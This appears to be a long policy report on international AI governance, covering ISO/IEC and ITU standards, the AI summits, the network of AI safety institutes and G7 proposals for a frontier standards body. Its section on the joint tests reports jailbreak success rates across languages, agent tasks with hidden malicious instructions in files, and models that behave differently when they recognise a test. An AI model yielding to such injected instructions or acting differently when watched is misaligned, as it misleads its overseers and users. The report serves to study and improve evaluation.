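The three organisations held their second International AI Standards Summit in Seoul on 2 and 3 December 2025, with more than 300 participants from 65 countries. (The first had taken place in New Delhi the year before.) ISO's *International Organizations align at International AI Standards Summit* (2025) lists four joint commitments:

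1. Take account of social effects as well as technical ones when writing standards.
2. Improve understanding of how standards and human rights affect each other.
3. Bring a wider range of people into writing and applying AI standards.
4. Work with companies and governments to build AI skills.

None of the four specifies a standard to write, a deadline or a budget, but they do respond to a real weakness. The Global Network Initiative, a coalition of companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, took part in the summit. Its *GNI at the Seoul AI Standards Summit* (2025) points out that some AI standards refer only to local legal requirements. A company could therefore follow the same standard in two countries and give people much weaker protection in one of them. The group called the statement an important first step and asked for human rights requirements in the specifications themselves.

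Other work by the three organisations has been more practical, though mostly not about safety. By July 2025, before the summit, they and other standards bodies had published two papers on standards for detecting deepfakes. In November 2026, ITU and the presidency of COP31, the UN climate conference in Antalya, launched a pledge on AI's environmental footprint. According to ITU (2026), signatories commit to measurable actions in line with internationally recognised standards. ITU has a new standard for assessing the environmental impact of AI systems, so here a political forum and a standards body are at least working on the same thing. The pledge is voluntary and too recent to have changed much.

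### SC 42 and the AI management standard

ISO and IEC have had a joint subcommittee on AI, SC 42, since 2017. Its best-known documents cover vocabulary and management more than testing particular models.

| Document | Year | What it provides |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 22989 | 2022 | Definitions of AI terms |
| ISO/IEC 23894 | 2023 | Guidance on managing AI risks |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | 2023 | Requirements for a company's AI management system |
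| ISO/IEC TS 8200 | 2024 | Principles for keeping automated AI systems controllable |
| ISO/IEC 42005 | 2025 | Guidance on assessing an AI system's effects on people and society |
| ISO/IEC 42006 | 2025 | Rules for the firms that audit companies against ISO/IEC 42001 |

ISO/IEC 42001 matters most in practice because a company can get a certificate for it. Anthropic announced that it had one in January 2025, and several large cloud providers have them too. The company hires a certification firm, whose auditors first read its documents and then interview staff and inspect records. A certificate normally lasts three years, with a shorter audit in each year between. The auditors check the following:

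1. **Scope.** The company has defined which products and activities the management system covers. It makes this choice itself, so a certificate may cover one product and leave out others.
2. **Responsibility.** Senior managers have approved an AI policy and given people the authority to carry it out.
3. **Risk.** The company has a repeatable method for finding and rating risks, and has decided how much risk it will accept.
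4. **Impact.** It has assessed what its systems could do to individuals, groups and society, and has kept the results.
5. **Controls.** It has compared its precautions with a list of 38 in the standard, on matters such as data, testing and suppliers, and has justified any that it left out.
6. **Correction.** It audits itself, reports the results to management and fixes what it finds.

Suppose a developer's policy is to test whether each new coding agent can break into a corporate network. The auditors will ask for the test plan, the results and the name of the manager who approved the release, but they will not rerun the test. If the agent broke in and the manager released it anyway, they will check whether the company followed its own rules for accepting risk. Two developers could both be certified even if one accepts a 1 in 1,000 chance of a serious incident and the other only 1 in 100,000.

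The certificate therefore describes how a company manages AI and does not prove that a model is safe. ISO and IEC had sensible reasons for this design, since a certificate for one version of a model would be out of date when the next came out. The records also help an investigator find out, after an accident, who knew about a risk and what they did. But the standard lets the company set its own limits on risk, which is partly why the European Commission would not use it for the AI Act.

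### ITU's standard for benchmarking foundation models

The ITU standard F.748.44, published in 2025, comes closer to covering how a model behaves. It deals with benchmarks for foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data and usable for many tasks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a way of scoring the answers. Under the standard, testers decide which abilities to test and how to score them, which data to use, how to run the test, and which tools to use.

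Settling these in advance makes results easier to compare. A tester still has to decide how many questions are enough. If a model answers a share p of n questions correctly, the uncertainty in its score (one standard error) is roughly

√(p × (1 − p) ÷ n)

If a model scores about 80 per cent on 500 questions, the standard error of its score is 1.8 percentage points. If one model gets 82 per cent and another 79, the standard error of the difference is about 2.5 points, assuming their mistakes are unrelated, so the gap could easily be luck. With 5,000 questions, the standard error of the difference falls to 0.8 points, and the same gap would be convincing.

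Even with a well-run benchmark, a government still has to decide what score is safe enough. A well-run benchmark also can't solve the problems the UN's scientific panel described, such as models that have memorised the answers or that behave differently when they recognise a test.

The ISO and ITU documents would be more useful together. An ISO/IEC 42001 audit can show that a company had to act on a bad test result, and a common benchmark would make it harder for the company to choose an easy test. But both are voluntary, and a company that wants a certificate can still test its models another way.

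### Frontier models and agents

None of the SC 42 documents in the table is specific to frontier models. The closest work is in SC 42's series on testing AI, ISO/IEC 42119, where it took up projects on red teaming (deliberate attempts to make a system fail or misbehave) and on the quality of systems that generate text. Both apply to frontier models and to systems such as a shop's customer service chatbot, so they are unlikely to address the dangers that only the most capable models pose.

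SC 42's definition of an AI agent, in ISO/IEC 22989, predates most agent products. It covers any automated entity that senses and responds to its environment and acts to achieve its goals, so it would include both a robot vacuum cleaner and software that can run a company's servers. ITU's work on agent identity and trust is more specific, but it concentrates on security, such as verifying an agent's identity, which does not prevent the agent from doing something its owner never wanted.

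The shortage of frontier standards is partly due to timing, since a project that began when capable agents first went on sale would only now be nearing completion. It is also because national bodies and companies propose the standards they need for their own products, and few have products that could cause a catastrophe. The Compact asked the standards bodies to cooperate but didn't give them a list of tests to write.

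### The fight over ITU's mandate in Doha

ITU's members set the limits of its AI work in *Resolution 214 (Bucharest, 2022)* (2022), which instructs the organisation to continue its work on AI "related to telecommunications/ICTs", within its mandate. ICT stands for information and communication technologies, a term that could cover almost any software. The resolution also acknowledges the role of others already working on AI, including UNESCO, the OECD and the joint ISO and IEC committee to which SC 42 belongs, but it doesn't specify where ITU's role should end.

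The United States helped to create the resolution. Canada and the United States' *Artificial intelligence technologies and telecommunications/ICTs* (2022) was one of the drafts behind it, and European governments supplied another. At ITU's standards assembly two years later, Australia, Canada and the United States' *Standardization activities of the ITU Telecommunication Standardization Sector on AI technologies* (2024) proposed a resolution on standards for AI "in support of telecommunications". Asian governments have wanted something broader. The Asia-Pacific Telecommunity's (APT's) *New Res (AI)*, a joint proposal led by a Chinese official, would have ITU write standards to ensure AI's "safety and trustworthiness", although still within telecommunications and ICTs.

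ITU meanwhile expanded its AI work. It now reports over 100 AI activities, most of them practical, such as training and disaster warnings. It also helps run the secretariat of the UN's AI panel and dialogue, which cover AI governance generally. In March 2026 its management asked the governing council for more money for AI. Like any organisation, ITU has an interest in expanding its work on a growing subject, but governments had also assigned it much of this work. In 2025, for example, members adopted an Egyptian proposal to help developing countries with AI, as MEA Tech Watch's *Egypt Leads Adoption of UN Resolution on AI in Telecom Development* reports.

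The disagreement peaked at ITU's Plenipotentiary Conference, its highest decision-making body, which met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. The African Telecommunications Union had listed ITU's role in AI governance among its main issues (ATU, 2026). Six proposals to change Resolution 214 came from the African, Arab and European regional groups, Australia, the United States, and China, India and Viet Nam jointly.

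Anthony Rutkowski, a telecommunications consultant, called five of the proposals modest in CircleID's *Maintaining the ITU “Artificial Intelligence” Resolution*. The more sweeping American proposal would have replaced "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" throughout, removed references to shared concerns, and barred ITU from work that supports AI governance, regulation or ethics. Read literally, the new term would also have excluded the resolution's ordinary subject, such as software that balances the load on a phone network, because it is not superintelligent.

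The United States proposed no change to the ITU's constitution in its *Proposals for the work of the Conference* (2026). The conference re-elected an American, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, as secretary-general.

There is a reasonable case for keeping ITU's mandate narrow. ISO and IEC already have a committee for general AI standards, ITU's technical expertise is in networks, and governments that wanted to control what AI systems may output could try to do so through ITU, where each has a vote. CircleID reports that the Internet Society raised a related objection before Doha, opposing proposals to extend ITU's remit to internet architecture and identifiers, as it had opposed New IP.

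But the American ban on supporting regulation would have gone well beyond preventing duplication. Many developing countries have no AI regulator and send few experts to SC 42, and ITU is one place where their officials can get training in AI policy. The ban could have ended that training without benefiting ISO or IEC.

According to Gibson, the conference agreed to promote the secure and interoperable use of AI, to support international AI standards and best practices "for more efficient, resilient" ICTs, and to help developing countries build skills. This is close to the 2022 resolution, which also stressed network efficiency. Gibson's summary uses the term "AI", not "superintelligence", so the new name probably wasn't adopted. It doesn't mention governance, regulation or ethics, which might mean the United States got part of what it wanted, or only that ITU chose to publicise less contentious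 points.

ITU's *Press Releases, Media Advisories and Statements* (2026) describes the result as consensus on AI. Outsiders cannot yet check this, because ITU has restricted the provisional text to authorised users. Of the 179 states that attended, 158 signed the final documents. The other 21 did not necessarily object, since delegations sometimes leave early or lack authority to sign.

### Who can afford to take part

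ISO's president, Sung Hwan Cho, said at the database launch that a third of SC 42's members were developing countries. SC 42 had roughly 65 members in 2025, including observers, so a third would be about 20, compared with more than 130 countries in the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN. Cho's figure, as Digital Watch reports it, doesn't separate participating members from observers.

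Membership costs less than experts' time and travel. If an expert costs an employer $150,000 a year, spends a fifth of their time on one standard and makes two $4,000 trips a year, the work costs $38,000 a year, or $114,000 over a three-year project. A large technology company can pay for a dozen such experts, while a charity or a small country's standards agency may struggle to pay for one. Companies have normally paid at least 31,800 Swiss francs a year for full membership of ITU's standards sector. Governments have their own seats, and anyone can download ITU's finished standards free, unlike most of ISO's and IEC's.

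Money would not solve the whole problem, because a country can get its travel costs paid and still have nobody who has worked on a large model. *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (Okolo and Raji, 2026) cites an estimate that 42 per cent of top-tier AI researchers move abroad, and describes universities in poorer countries that lack specialist teachers and computing power. Training helps a little. A project funded by Japan taught 253 people from 16 countries about AI and standards in 2025.

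Civil society groups face an additional obstacle at ISO and IEC, where they need either a national body to nominate their experts or a formal liaison with the committee. In Seoul, the Global Network Initiative asked for practical support as well as an invitation. The third commitment in the Seoul Statement could provide that support, but only with funding. The EU already funds consumer groups and trade unions to work on European standards, and ISO, IEC and ITU could ask governments for similar funding.

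### China's 29 standards

China has the people and the money to take part. On 24 November 2026, Sun Wei, an official at its market regulator, said that the country was leading work on 29 general AI standards at ISO and IEC, in areas such as data governance and trustworthiness. Fu reports that China is coordinating and promoting a further 49 standards for particular industries, which is a weaker claim than leading them. The government presented this as a move from active participation to leadership. It is also having 78 of its national AI standards translated into 12 languages.

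Those who see this as growing influence can point out that whoever leads a project usually writes the first draft. Later drafts tend to keep its structure and definitions, because changing them takes effort and most members have other work. Chinese companies may also know the text early enough to design products around it, which gives them an advantage if importing countries then write the standard into their contracts. The translations could have a similar effect in countries without their own AI standards.

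China's role can also look like ordinary participation. It has one vote in a ballot, as Rwanda does, and it needs other countries' votes and experts to start a project. For example, experts from 16 countries are working on a Chinese-led standard for AI in smart cities. An American body runs SC 42's secretariat. One would expect a country with so many AI companies to lead many projects, and few people would be suspicious if Germany did the same in machine tools.

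The totals can't settle this, because a short guidance document counts the same as a standard that regulators might cite. Comparing the first and final drafts of the 29 to see how much other countries changed would be more informative. The evidence so far suggests moderate influence. National bodies voted down WAPI, China's Wi-Fi security standard, in 2006. ISO/IEC 5259-4, the data quality standard that Chinese officials present as a success in Europe, got through the committee, but it gives companies no legal advantage under the EU's AI Act.

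## The AI summits and the network of AI safety institutes

Governments have also discussed advanced AI at a series of summits outside the UN and the standards bodies. The first, at Bletchley Park in England in November 2023, led Britain and the United States to set up AI safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models and study their risks. The second, in Seoul in May 2024, led to an international network of these institutes. Later summits focused more on access to AI and investment in it, while the network continued to develop ways to test models.

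### From Bletchley Park to New Delhi

| Summit | Who signed the declaration | Who stayed out | Results that others could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | Nobody who attended | Two safety institutes and an international scientific report |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Ten countries and the EU | China | Companies' safety commitments and the institutes' network |
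| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 countries, with the EU and the African Union | The United States and the United Kingdom | A foundation for public-interest AI, with an initial $400 million |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries, including the United States, the United Kingdom and China | Few major powers | Company pledges on usage data and multilingual tests |

The Bletchley declaration warned that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", but it gave its signatories no specific duties. The institutes were a more practical result. TIME reported that Britain and the United States wanted their own technical staff to evaluate the leading models, and that other countries followed. A smaller group, without China, also agreed with the main developers that governments should test models before release. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China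 divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that the American institute signed testing agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI in 2024, and with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026.

The governments at Bletchley also commissioned the International AI Safety Report, which Yoshua Bengio chairs. An interim version appeared before the Seoul summit, and full reports appeared before the Paris and New Delhi summits. The report summarises research without recommending policies. The 2026 edition warned that pre-release test results do not reliably predict how a model will behave in use.

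Each host chooses the agenda, and the summits' official titles have changed accordingly. Britain held an AI Safety Summit, France an AI Action Summit and India an AI Impact Summit. In Paris, President Macron announced €109 billion of private investment in French AI. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said he had come to talk about opportunity, not safety, and the United States refused to sign a statement on "inclusive and sustainable" AI. Britain also refused, but because it thought the text was too vague about global governance and too weak on national security.

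The New Delhi summit focused on skills, affordable computing and AI's benefits for development. Several developers promised to publish anonymous statistics on how people use their models and to improve tests in more languages. The summit's declaration is voluntary and contains few demands. The United States signed it, although the head of its delegation said that his government rejected global governance of AI.

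There was a good case for the wider agenda, since most countries have no frontier developer to restrain and their citizens need AI that works in their own languages. But a government can check whether a company has published a safety policy far more easily than whether AI has become inclusive. *The Future of the AI Summit Series* (Velasco, Schuler and colleagues, 2026), an Oxford Martin School briefing, concludes that the summits' long-term influence has been limited because hosts drive the agenda and the organisation is informal. Switzerland is due to host the next summit in Geneva in 2027.

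### How far companies kept the Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul, and four more joined later. The first group included Zhipu, from China, and G42, from the United Arab Emirates. Each company promised to:

1. assess the severe risks of its frontier models before releasing them;
2. set thresholds above which it would consider a risk intolerable;
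3. explain how its safeguards would keep the risk below those thresholds;
4. not develop or release a model if the safeguards could not do so;
5. publish a safety framework covering all this before the Paris summit, and report on how it was following it.

The publishing deadline is the easiest part to check. In March 2025, a month after the Paris summit, the research group METR found published policies from 12 of the 20 companies. Mistral and Zhipu were among those missing from its list.

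It is harder to tell whether companies follow their frameworks. In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public but published safety documentation only weeks later. Sixty British parliamentarians accused it of breaking its Seoul promise, which Google denied. Companies can also rewrite the frameworks. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its framework to let it relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without similar ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unconditional promise to stop training if its safeguards fell behind, arguing that a developer that stopped alone would leave less careful ones in the lead. The argument is reasonable, but it means that the fourth commitment weakens as competition increases.

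No government or international body was responsible for checking the commitments, so outside researchers and campaigners checked them. Part of what the companies promised has since become law. The EU's code of practice asks signatories for a safety framework, and a California law that took effect in January 2026 requires large frontier developers to publish one and follow it. The Seoul text gave legislators a model that companies had already accepted, which made it harder for those companies to call the requirement unworkable.

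### The institutes' network

The US commerce secretary, Gina Raimondo, announced the network of AI safety institutes in Seoul. Italy and Germany signed its founding statement but did not become members, and Kenya filled the last of the ten places, according to CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024). The other members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They launched the network in San Francisco in November 2024, with the United States as its first chair. ANSI's *U.S. Launches International AI Safety Network with Global Partners* (2024) lists three areas of work: risks from AI-generated content, tests of foundation models and risk assessments of advanced systems.

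Members of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes met in San Diego in December 2025 and confirmed a change of name and mandate, as CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science* reported. It is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. Britain and the United States had already removed "safety" from the names of their institutes, now the AI Security Institute and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

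The new name probably helped keep the United States in the network. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) states that CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence". The network's narrower purpose is to work on how to measure, while governments decide what result is acceptable. The seismologists who prepared the nuclear test ban had a similar role. Britain took over as coordinator for 2026.

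The network still has ten members, but others are interested. Germany decided in June 2026 to create an institute that will work with foreign partners on common standards, according to *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries* (Wählisch, 2026). The government has not yet decided the institute's mandate or what happens if its researchers find a serious risk.

Access to models is a bigger problem than membership. Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain’s AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* that the British institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release, but it has no legal power to demand a model and so depends on developers' goodwill. In the United States, an executive order of June 2026 set up a voluntary scheme that gives the government up to 30 days with a model before release. Tanner and colleagues note that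 the order puts the Treasury and two security agencies in charge, and that it is unclear whether the scheme will include CAISI's testing.

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rest entirely on tests by the companies or by outside firms they choose. The British and American institutes also run tests, so "entirely" is too strong, but they test only what a company agrees to show them.

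### Three joint tests

The network has published three joint exercises, meant mainly to find out whether institutes in different countries could run the same test and get the same result.

| Exercise | Members taking part | Models | Tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | Three: Singapore, the UK and the US | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading comprehension and questions in 14 languages |
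| First results in February 2025 | Nine, all but the US | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Harmful requests in ten languages |
| Results in July 2025 | Nine, all but the US | Two unnamed models as agents, and two more in the hacking tests | Fraud and data leaks in nine languages, and hacking challenges |

The first exercise deliberately used easy public tests so that any differences would come from the testers. In the mathematics test, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step. It scored 96.4 per cent in the United States, 94.8 in Britain and only 89.9 in Singapore. The teams then compared their code and the model's answers, and traced the differences to limits on answer length and to how each program extracted the final number from the text. After the correction, Singapore's score rose to 96.2 (Singapore AI Safety Institute, *A Pilot Testing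 Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, 2024). More than 60 per cent of the mistakes Singapore first counted therefore came from the test setup.

In the reading test, each institute wrote its own instructions for the model. The American institute spent extra time refining its instructions and got a score of 82.7, against 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in Britain. All three scores are valid, but the American one is closer to the best the model can do, and the British one is closer to what a user might get from a simple request. A safety standard would have to specify which of the two testers should measure, because a regulator looking for dangerous abilities needs to know the best the model can do.

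#### Harmful requests in ten languages

For the second exercise, the institutes translated more than 6,000 prompts and used them to test two models. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and attempts to trick a model into ignoring its rules. A third model judged the answers, and people then checked them. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that one model gave acceptable answers 85.1 per cent of the time on average and the other 73.7 per cent. Results were usually slightly worse in other languages than in English. Attempts to trick one of the models succeeded 63.7 per cent of the time in Japanese and 26.3 per cent in English.

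The AI judge disagreed with people on 18.9 per cent of the Japanese answers and 15 per cent of the Telugu ones. The Japanese team's detailed figures are more worrying than these averages. People found 81 of one model's 400 answers unacceptable, and the judge missed 40 of them. For the other model, it missed 19 out of 30. It often accepted an answer that opened with a warning and then gave the harmful information. It never rejected an answer that people had accepted. Vij and colleagues consider the judge promising as a screening tool, but a screen should above all avoid missing dangerous cases, and this one missed about half or more for each model.

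Translation also changed what the test measured. In Malay, a request to "forge" handwriting became a request to "copy" it. A prompt about reproducing T.S. Eliot's *The Waste Land* was meant to test respect for copyright, but the poem is out of copyright in Canada, where the Cantonese annotators worked. Some Telugu answers were so garbled that an annotator could mark them safe even though the model had not refused. A single institute testing only in English would not have found these problems.

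#### Agents

*Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes the third exercise. In the part that Singapore led, AI agents received 156 tasks in each language, along with simulated tools such as email and banking. Some tasks were openly criminal, while others were innocent but led the agent to a file with hidden malicious instructions. Of the two models tested, one passed 46 per cent of the tasks on average and the other 23 per cent.

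These figures are lower than in the second exercise, but not all the remaining cases involved harm. Refusing an innocent task also counted as a failure, and about 30 per cent of the innocent tasks in English failed for technical reasons. Lack of skill could also make an agent look safe. In Farsi, agents often began a harmful task but could not finish it because they used the tools incorrectly. The Canadian team that studied these results expects the models to become less safe in Farsi as their Farsi improves. A few agents also seemed to notice that the situation was simulated.

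Britain, Australia and the EU's AI Office ran the hacking tests, with 40 professional-level challenges and 79 easier ones. They gave each of the two models ten attempts at every task and varied one setting at a time. Removing a tool or rewording the instructions made no significant difference. Doubling the amount of text a model could process, from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens, hardly helped. Making the models' choices more random lowered one model's success rate but not the other's.

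On the easier challenges, one model solved 45 of the 79 tasks on some attempts and failed them on others, so a single run would have given a misleading picture. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, its chance of at least one success in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model that succeeds one time in five would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. The ten-attempt figure is more relevant for a criminal who can keep trying, while the average success rate suits a company that wants to know how reliable a product is.

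Faults in the test also lowered the scores. A keyword search found signs of technical problems in 40 per cent of one model's failed attempts and 13 per cent of the other's. In one task, the instructions gave the wrong name for a file, which caused four of ten attempts to fail. The list of key findings in the published account also names the wrong model as the one sensitive to randomness.

### What makes a test repeatable

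After these exercises and the San Diego meeting, the members published eight points of agreement. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* advises testers to state their purpose in advance, describe their methods fully enough for others to repeat them, report the uncertainty and read the transcripts for faults. In July 2026 the network met in Seoul and completed its first guidance document, for outside firms and researchers who test models. According to the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026), the guidance covers choosing a benchmark, making results comparable, getting a model to perform at the level the test is meant to measure, and keeping records.

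Each part of the advice would have prevented a specific mistake in the joint tests. An agreed answer length would have removed much of Singapore's gap in mathematics, and a review of the transcripts would have caught the misnamed file.

The members disagree about how much freedom a report template should allow. Publishing a test in full can also help people who want to misuse a model. The Canadian institute favours publishing methods as openly as possible while withholding sensitive material, such as questions about chemical and biological weapons. But outsiders cannot repeat a test without the questions, so on the most dangerous subjects institutes will have to share them confidentially or trust one another's results.

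The joint tests mostly used open models that any institute could run on its own computers, and none of the models was the most capable of its time. The tests therefore do not show that ten governments could work together under the hardest conditions, testing a company's unreleased model in little time and under the company's confidentiality rules.

### Should the institutes write standards first?

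In 2024 Fort proposed that institutes in the countries that signed the Seoul Declaration agree on tests and safety thresholds, and later submit them to SC 42, the ISO and IEC committee on AI. The institutes have technical staff and can revise a text quickly, whereas Fort describes most SC 42 members as general standards organisations without deep expertise in AI. The committee would also receive evidence that the tests work, because the institutes would already have used them.

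Fort acknowledges the main objection, that a group of mostly rich, like-minded countries would lack legitimacy. The network has one African member and none from Latin America. China attended Bletchley but is not a member, as Silicon UK's *US To Host International Network of AI Safety Institutes In November* noted. Other countries could reasonably suspect that a finished text from this group would leave them little to decide. Fort therefore suggests other groups for other subjects, such as talks between the United States and China on incident response plans, and SC 42 for vocabulary.

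A later vote in SC 42 would partly answer the objection. The committee had 39 participating members when Fort wrote, so a draft would need 26 favourable votes if all of them took part. If all nine countries in the network voted for it, they would still need 17 others. The vote would be a weaker safeguard if the network's members had already written the test into their own laws, because companies would then follow it whatever SC 42 decided.

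The network might also face a rival. Tanner and colleagues report that in July 2026 a Chinese government research academy launched an initiative to pool tests for foundation models and invited organisations worldwide to join. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (Qiao, Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2026), a study for the China-based World Internet Conference, assessed 24 countries and found most of them weaker in technical evaluation than in setting up institutions. It also calls for coordinated tests with comparable results. Governments inside and outside the network thus want much the same thing, and would gain little from two incompatible sets of tests.

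So far, the institutes have carried out only the first half of Fort's proposal. The network's July 2026 announcement mentions coordination with standards bodies but no text submitted to ISO or IEC. The guidance builds on the American document NIST AI 800-2, so the clearest transfer has been from one member to the network. The network also faces a procedural obstacle because it has no vote in SC 42, and each institute would have to work through its country's national body.

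The parts that look ready for SC 42 are modest: what a test report must contain, how many attempts to run and how to check for technical faults. Safety thresholds are not ready, and the network may never propose any now that its purpose has changed. A common report format would still help governments tell whether two results are comparable before relying on either.

### A secretariat and two tracks

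Velasco, Bengio and colleagues propose making the summits more consistent through a lasting secretariat, agendas that successive hosts coordinate, technical meetings between summits, and two tracks of participation. The two tracks would let the summits grow as public events without crowding out the work on frontier AI.

The secretariat is the strongest of these ideas. When France took over from South Korea, no permanent staff was responsible for asking 20 companies for the frameworks they had promised. A small office could keep a public list of commitments, deadlines and results, and pass unfinished work to the next host, without a treaty or the power to punish anyone. However, it would need funding, and hosts that value control of the agenda may not want an office that reminds them of previous hosts' promises.

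Having two tracks is harder to justify to countries outside the smaller track. A group limited to governments with frontier developers or testing institutes could discuss technical risks in more detail, but it would leave out most of the countries that joined at the New Delhi summit. Open membership criteria would help, such as admitting any country that contributes staff or test material. A country does not need a frontier developer to contribute. Kenya's team, for example, wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the third joint exercise.

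The technical meetings already exist in part, since the network has met alongside major AI research conferences and took its work to the New Delhi summit. The summits lack a way to assign the institutes a task and get the results back. Governments in Geneva could ask the network for a common test report by a set date and invite SC 42 to turn it into a standard. This would require little of them, and anyone could check at the following summit whether the institutes had delivered the report.

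## The G7 and the proposal for a frontier AI standards body

The companies that made safety commitments at the Seoul summit had no office to report to. The G7 has done slightly better. Since 2025 an organisation has published AI developers' answers to a G7 questionnaire, though nobody checks whether the answers are true. At a G7 summit in June 2026, the heads of the largest AI companies proposed a more ambitious step, a standards body led by the United States. By September three of the companies were planning to set one up themselves.

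### What companies report under the Hiroshima code

Japan started the Hiroshima AI Process when it chaired the G7 in 2023. On 30 October, two days before the Bletchley summit, G7 leaders published a voluntary code of conduct for organisations that develop advanced AI. It lists 11 actions, such as testing for risks before release, watching for misuse afterwards and protecting models from theft. The tenth is to help develop international technical standards and use them where appropriate, but it doesn't name a standard or a body.

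The OECD, which advises its mostly rich member countries on economic policy, turned the code into a questionnaire and opened it to companies in February 2025. The questionnaire's seven parts cover how a company identifies risks, how it manages them and secures its systems, what it publishes about its models, how it governs itself and handles incidents, how it labels AI-generated content, what safety research it pays for, and how it serves wider human interests. Companies answer in their own words, and the OECD posts the answers online.

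Twenty organisations had responded when the OECD analysed the first reports in September 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several Japanese companies, such as NTT and Fujitsu. Although a fair share of the leading American developers had responded, very few of the organisations that build AI had done so.

The OECD does not inspect models or interview staff to verify companies' answers, and a company that reports nothing faces no penalty. The answers are also hard to compare. A company can answer a question about red teaming by describing who attacked its model and what they found, or by saying only that it carries out red teaming.

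Customers can still quote the reports in contract negotiations, and in the United States a false public statement may count as a deceptive business practice. But a government cannot use the reports to determine whether a new model is safe to release. The Next Web's *Anthropic and Google DeepMind called for a US-led AI coalition* describes the G7's record since Hiroshima as principles and codes of conduct without enforceable rules.

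### The lunch at Évian

France hosted the 2026 G7 summit at Évian-les-Bains, and about a dozen technology executives had lunch with the leaders on its last day, 17 June. Five days earlier, the American government had imposed export controls on Anthropic's two most advanced models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, over a reported way around their safeguards. Anthropic complied by switching both off worldwide, which showed the other leaders how quickly a decision in Washington could cut off their countries' access to a model.

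Sam Altman of OpenAI spoke first among the executives, according to Semafor's *AI CEOs pitch G7 leaders on global standards forum for advanced models* (2026). He proposed an international forum that would set accepted testing standards, analyse capabilities and risks impartially, and give governments a place to cooperate. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wanted "a U.S.-led standards body" that worked closely with other democracies, as quoted in Brookings' *G7 should accept AI standards offer, but make it enforceable* (2026). Dario Amodei of Anthropic urged the countries not to "splinter". The Next Web reports that he also asked for structured access to frontier models, chip trade that excluded China, and cooperation against cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

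All three wanted American leadership, but a month later they had settled on quite different institutions, which Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) compared.

| | Model for the new body | Who would have the final say |
|---|---|---|
| Amodei | The Federal Aviation Administration | A federal agency that could block a release from its first day |
| Hassabis | FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulator | An industry-funded body under federal oversight, voluntary at first |
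| Altman | The International Atomic Energy Agency | A US-led international forum with a role in certification |

Arthur Mensch, who runs the French developer Mistral, warned about who would own the standards. Mistral has a commercial interest in the matter because it competes with the American companies, but the concern is serious. The owner of a standard controls how it is revised and can decide who may certify products against it. If an American body owned the standards, a European company could pass every test and still have no say in how the tests changed.

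OpenAI gave a more enthusiastic account of the lunch. Its global affairs chief, Chris Lehane, described countries and companies "coalescing" around a forum for democracies, and said he hoped common standards would help secure their continued access to frontier models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, agreed that the United States could lead a coalition. He compared the forum to the Financial Stability Board, which he once chaired. The G20 set up that board in 2009 to coordinate financial regulators, and it too has no binding powers.

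The lunch produced no binding commitments. Bitter (2026) reports in *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* that the leaders did agree at the summit to share data and to support impartial evaluations and common methods for assessing AI models. They did not assign a standards body to write those methods. Bitter also notes that the other G7 members were spending heavily to depend less on American AI, which makes it doubtful that they would let an American organisation take charge of testing it.

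### How a FINRA for AI would work

Google published the first detailed plan on 25 June, eight days after the lunch. Google's *A Pragmatic Approach to AI Governance in America* (2026) calls the proposed body a frontier AI regulatory organisation, or FARO. Hassabis followed on 14 July with a personal essay, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, and told Axios that the body should also be able to coordinate an industry-wide slowdown if the dangers grew. Put together, the two proposals would work roughly as follows:

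1. A company becomes a member once it has developed a frontier model. Google would start with a threshold of 10²⁶ training operations and replace it with a test of what a model can do.
2. The company publishes its own safety framework, with risk thresholds, security measures and a plan for incidents.
3. It submits each new frontier model for review up to 30 days before release. The body tests it for dangerous cyber, biological and deceptive capabilities.
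4. Once a year, outside auditors check whether the company has followed its framework. They report to the body in confidence.
5. As the body agrees on technical standards, the auditors begin to check models against those as well. The review, voluntary at first, becomes a condition of selling the model in the United States.

The starting threshold already looks too high, since most of Anthropic's 2026 models fell below it. Anthropic would probably still have to join because of its largest models, but a competitor that trained as efficiently could stay out with an equally capable model.

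The early audits would also be weak. Google wants auditors to work from a predefined set of documents, such as the summaries companies publish with their models, and to let a company respond with a correction plan before the report is final. These limits protect trade secrets, and giving a company time to fix a fault is sensible. But an auditor who sees only the standard documents is unlikely to find a risk that the company left out of them, and the public would not see the report.

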